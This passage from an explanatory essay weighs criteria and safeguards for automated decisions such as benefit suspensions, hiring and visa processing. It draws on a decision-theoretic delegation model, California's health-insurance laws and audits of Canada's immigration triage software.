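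Using the worst grade avoids these problems but discards most of the information. Benefit suspensions and job rejections tie at 3, although the benefit office mainly needs to find unusual cases and the employer mainly needs to treat people with more consideration. The employer's result would still be 3 if all its other grades worsened to 3.

With a gate, the result depends on where the assessor sets the threshold. A threshold of 3 allows the benefit office to automate every suspension, while a threshold of 2 rules out automation for both the office and the employer. This makes a gate easy to check but also tempting to manipulate, because an office that wants to automate only has to argue for a grade one point lower.

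A larger fault in all three methods is that the assessor grades only the software. If the software doesn't make the decision, someone or something else will, so the assessor should also grade the realistic alternative. The grades for people in the next table are also invented.

| Decision | Realistic human alternative | Human's grades, in the same order | Software's sum | Human's sum | Difference |
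|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | A clerk with the photographs | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic braking | A driver | 0, 4, 0, 1, 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Benefit suspension | A caseworker who telephones first | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Rejection of job applicants | A recruiter skimming 300 CVs | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

On these figures, a human improves benefit suspensions most and hardly improves job rejections, which had the highest sum. An employer that replaced its software with the hurried recruiter would gain very little. It would do better to give the recruiter more time or to change what information the software uses.

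For braking, even this comparison is misleading. The driver has a better sum than the software, mainly because it is clearer who answers for the driver's mistakes. But the driver also fails the irreversibility gate, since braking too late can kill, as can braking wrongly. The grades reflect how bad a mistake would be but not how often mistakes happen. If the software prevents ten deaths for every one it causes, that should count for more than a two-point difference between the sums.

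### Should only the result count?

Someone who draws this lesson from braking may want to drop the grades and delegate whenever the expected result is better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical version of this position. In its model, Alice decides whether to let an agent choose for her by considering three things: the agent's accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts), its alignment (how closely its goals match hers) and its reach (the problems and options it has access to). She is unsure about all three, so she works with probabilities.

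Alice scores each way of deciding as the expected loss from wrong choices minus the expected gain from right ones, so a lower score is better. She delegates if the agent's score on the problems it would face is no higher than her own score on the problems she would face.

In one example, Alice can choose to open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each with the same probability. Opening it earns her 2 on average, so she always does. Bob is better informed because he can look into another box and rule out one of the three values. But his interests differ from hers, because opening the first box pays him either 4 more or 3 less than it pays Alice, with equal probability. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and goals as Alice but can also open two good boxes that she can't reach. The table gives Alice's average payoff in each case, calculated from these set-ups. The case with identical goals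 is an added variation.

| What Bob brings | Alice decides | Bob decides |
|---|---|---|
| Better information, identical goals | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Better information, different goals | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Access to better boxes, same information and goals | 0.67 | 1.90 |

Alice should not delegate the decision to Bob, because the harm from his different goals would slightly outweigh the benefit of his information. If he knew a little more, it would be better for her to delegate despite the difference in goals.

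Herrmann and colleagues also describe a cautious Bob, who dislikes large losses more than Alice does. Alice can open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, but on her own she never would. If Bob decides for her, she gains about $23 on average. They conclude that she should delegate even if she pays him $50 each time, but by a simple calculation of expected money, she would then lose money. The example still shows that an agent can be useful without sharing all of one's preferences.

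In the model, Alice can rationally let the agent decide every problem only if, on learning exactly what it believes and wants, she would agree with how it ranks the options. This is close to perfect alignment. For a particular kind of problem, she can accept more disagreement if the agent's accuracy or reach makes up for it. But wider reach can also make things worse if it gives the agent access to more harmful options. Alice could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but Herrmann and colleagues note that this suits low-stakes, repeated decisions better than grave ones.

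This calculation can include much of what the five criteria cover. An irreversible harm counts as a large loss, and a missed exception is a mistake like any other. If Alice cares about dignity, she can give it a value. A supporter of the outcome-only position can therefore say that the criteria are a useful checklist of possible losses, and that a gate merely treats one of those losses as too large for any benefit to outweigh.

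But Alice is deciding about her own money. When a welfare office wrongly suspends a benefit, the claimant bears the loss. The expected result may be excellent for the office and terrible for the claimant, and the model doesn't specify whose losses to count. The office should count everybody's, but somebody has to make it do so, and that is a large part of what accountability is for. The model also assumes that Alice can rank any two outcomes, which people facing a hard choice between values can't always do.

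Gates are also useful in practice because the organisation that wants to automate usually estimates the results itself, and its estimate may be wrong or biased in its own favour. The Australian government expected large savings from Robodebt. A rule against raising a debt without evidence of the person's earnings in each fortnight would have stopped the scheme, whatever the forecast. Gates will sometimes block a good system, so they make most sense where estimates are unreliable and a mistake would be grave. They make less sense for automatic braking, where engineers can run thousands of tests before anyone drives the car.

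The outcome-only position is still right to object when people reject a more accurate system to protect dignity or allow for exceptions without saying how many more mistakes they would accept and who would suffer them. They should state both, because the five grades don't include the number of additional mistakes that would be acceptable.

### A safeguard for each concern

An organisation can respond to each grade separately instead of combining them, so that nobody has to decide how much dignity should count against irreversibility. The parking office adds a box for unusual circumstances and has a clerk read what people write there. The carmaker tests for false alarms, records every emergency stop and accepts liability. The benefit office keeps paying until a caseworker has spoken to the claimant. The employer publishes what it is looking for and lets applicants correct their details before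 it rejects them.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), a law about health insurers that use software to review treatment requests, largely works this way. Some of its safeguards also apply when no software is involved.

| Criterion | Safeguard in the California law |
|---|---|
| Accountability | A refusal sent to the patient's doctor names the professional responsible and gives a direct telephone number; the regulator can inspect the software and fine the insurer |
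| Reversibility | Decisions before treatment are due within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases; care already under way continues until the patient's doctor has agreed on a plan |
| Dignity | The patient gets clear written reasons and can file a grievance; the software may not rely only on data about groups |
| Value conflict | Insurers must file their criteria with the regulator for approval and disclose them to the public on request |
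| Exceptions | A clinician must consider the patient's history and individual circumstances |

The law fits the value conflict criterion least well. Publishing the criteria lets people see how an insurer decides what counts as necessary, but it gives patients no say in that decision. The law also requires that the software "does not directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient, which no human or machine reviewer can guarantee.

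The criteria still conflict even when each has a matching safeguard. A clinician with a five-day deadline has less time for each patient's history, and a benefit office that continues benefits until it has held a hearing will pay some people who were never entitled to the money. The safeguards do make the conflict easier to see, because the office has to set a deadline and a budget, and people can argue about both.

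### Let software approve and people refuse

A simpler way to resolve the conflict, as in the home-care example, is to let software approve requests but never refuse them, because a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval. The difference can be extreme in medicine. The office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California law, warned that wrongful denials based on algorithms can lead to death.

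Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has used this design since 2018. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains how the design works for applications to extend a visit. The software sorts the applications and confirms that the routine ones meet the eligibility requirements. It passes the others to an officer without recommending a refusal, and officers approve most of them. An officer then does the security and criminal checks on every application, makes the final decision and can overturn the software's finding. For some other types of application, the department automates the whole approval.

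The department's own figures suggest that the design saves a lot of work. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the eligibility check for simple visitor visa applications became 87% faster. This figure covers only that step, not how long applicants wait for an answer.

The best evidence about waiting comes from a different programme, for spouses and partners already living in Canada. The department introduced similar software there in April 2021, hoping the time saved would speed up the remaining applications. The Auditor General of Canada found that applications with an automated eligibility decision took 7.7 months on average, compared with 9.5 months for the others. The software sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited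 twice as long for a final decision. Indian and South Korean citizens got automated decisions more often and waited less than average.

The department had followed Canada's directive on automated decisions. It had assessed the software's impact, obtained an outside review and planned to check that the software decided as an officer would. These steps concerned the software's decisions, but the disadvantage was the longer wait for applications handled manually. The department knew about this difference and had no plan to reduce it. It also did not check whether waiting times had fallen overall.

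Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada argued in reply that the software puts nobody on hold (*PACP*, 2023, a briefing for a parliamentary committee). It said applications go to officers because they need more work, for instance when they involve children or kinds of documents that officers rarely see. Equal waiting times were therefore "not expected or possible". The department promised to monitor the difference in waiting times and to plan a remedy if more staff would help.

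Part of this reply is convincing. The audit compares two groups of applications after the software had separated them, and the harder ones would have taken longer anyway, so it doesn't show how long Haitian applicants would have waited without the software. The older procedure also treated applicants unequally. In the department's overseas work, the Nairobi office had about half the staff of the Ankara office and almost double the workload, and officers often finished new applications before old ones. But whether an applicant's documents are rare depends on where the applicant comes from. A rule that speeds up familiar cases will favour nationalities that already apply in large numbers, even if nationality is not part of the rule.

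Some invented figures show how a refusal queue can get slower even after software takes over most of the applications. An office receives 1,000 applications a month, of which 600 are routine and take 20 minutes each, and 400 are difficult and take two hours each. The routine ones need 200 hours of staff time and the difficult ones 800, so software that handles the routine applications takes over 60% of the files but only 20% of the work. If a manager cuts the staff by 60% to match the number of files, the remaining 400 hours are enough for only 200 difficult applications, and the queue grows by 200 a month.

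The queue can also affect officers' decisions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants don't qualify, and all of them are among the difficult cases. Officers used to refuse one application in ten, but now they refuse one in four of those they see. No individual applicant's case has changed, yet an officer who spends all day on such files may start to expect a refusal. To prevent this, the department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). Das and colleagues report that, for visitor visas, it also withholds the sorting rules from officers. Withholding the rules protects officers' independence, but it prevents them from telling an applicant why her file took the slow route.

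Applicants often don't know whether software sorted their applications, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, so they can't object. Das and colleagues also read online discussions among visa applicants. One pregnant woman, whose parents had already been refused visitor visas, was trying to decide whether to apply again before the birth. The department's assessment had rated the software's effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. People who post on such forums may be unusually worried or unlucky, and the software may not have caused their delays. But the applicants are describing the wait for a decision, whereas the assessment rated the effects of the software's decisions themselves.

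Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* reports that immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation, saying that officers now spend less time on each file and refuse people in stock phrases. One woman's refusal cited her family ties in Canada, although her children were in the Philippines. The immigration department denies that technology is driving the increase and points to record numbers of applications and decisions, which could explain much of it. The figures don't settle the dispute, but they do show that reserving refusals for human officers doesn't guarantee that they are made carefully.

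When places are limited, automatic approvals can harm other applicants. Canada admits a set number of permanent residents each year, and the audit found that officials finished the automatically approved applications sooner to meet higher targets. An easy case that gets a place in December may leave a difficult one waiting until the next year. The same would happen if software gave the last forty parking spaces to people with simple files before a clerk had opened the carer's letter. When places are scarce, the office should set some aside for the slower queue or assess both groups before allocating any.

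California's insurance law sets deadlines for human review to limit the harm from waiting. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and a clinician must decide within the periods in the table. The law is less clear about approvals. It doesn't expressly forbid software from granting a request, but it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which, read strictly, could include approvals.

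According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), the state regulator will audit denial rates and can fine insurers that miss deadlines or misuse AI. No figures seem to have been published yet on whether denials have become rarer or better founded. A lower denial rate alone would not show that the law works, since insurers could also lower it by approving useless treatment. California already reserved medical denials for qualified professionals before this law, so the law's effect depends largely on whether they now read the files. A doctor who rejects claims as quickly as Cigna's doctors reportedly did would hardly be considering each patient's circumstances.

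Sometimes it is better to remove the queue by no longer requiring approval. The Los Angeles Times' *California Law Targets Prior Authorization for 90%-Approved Care* describes SB 306, a 2025 law under which insurers must, by January 2028, stop requiring advance approval for many services that they approve at least 90% of the time. If insurers approve 920 of 1,000 requests for a scan, 920 patients will no longer wait for permission, and the insurers will pay for up to 80 scans that they would have refused. Insurers object that advance approval protects patients from unnecessary procedures, and regulators can leave a service off the list because of fraud or overuse. Performing 80 unnecessary scans may be acceptable if the scan is cheap and safe, but performing 80 unnecessary risky operations probably isn't, so somebody still has to read those requests.
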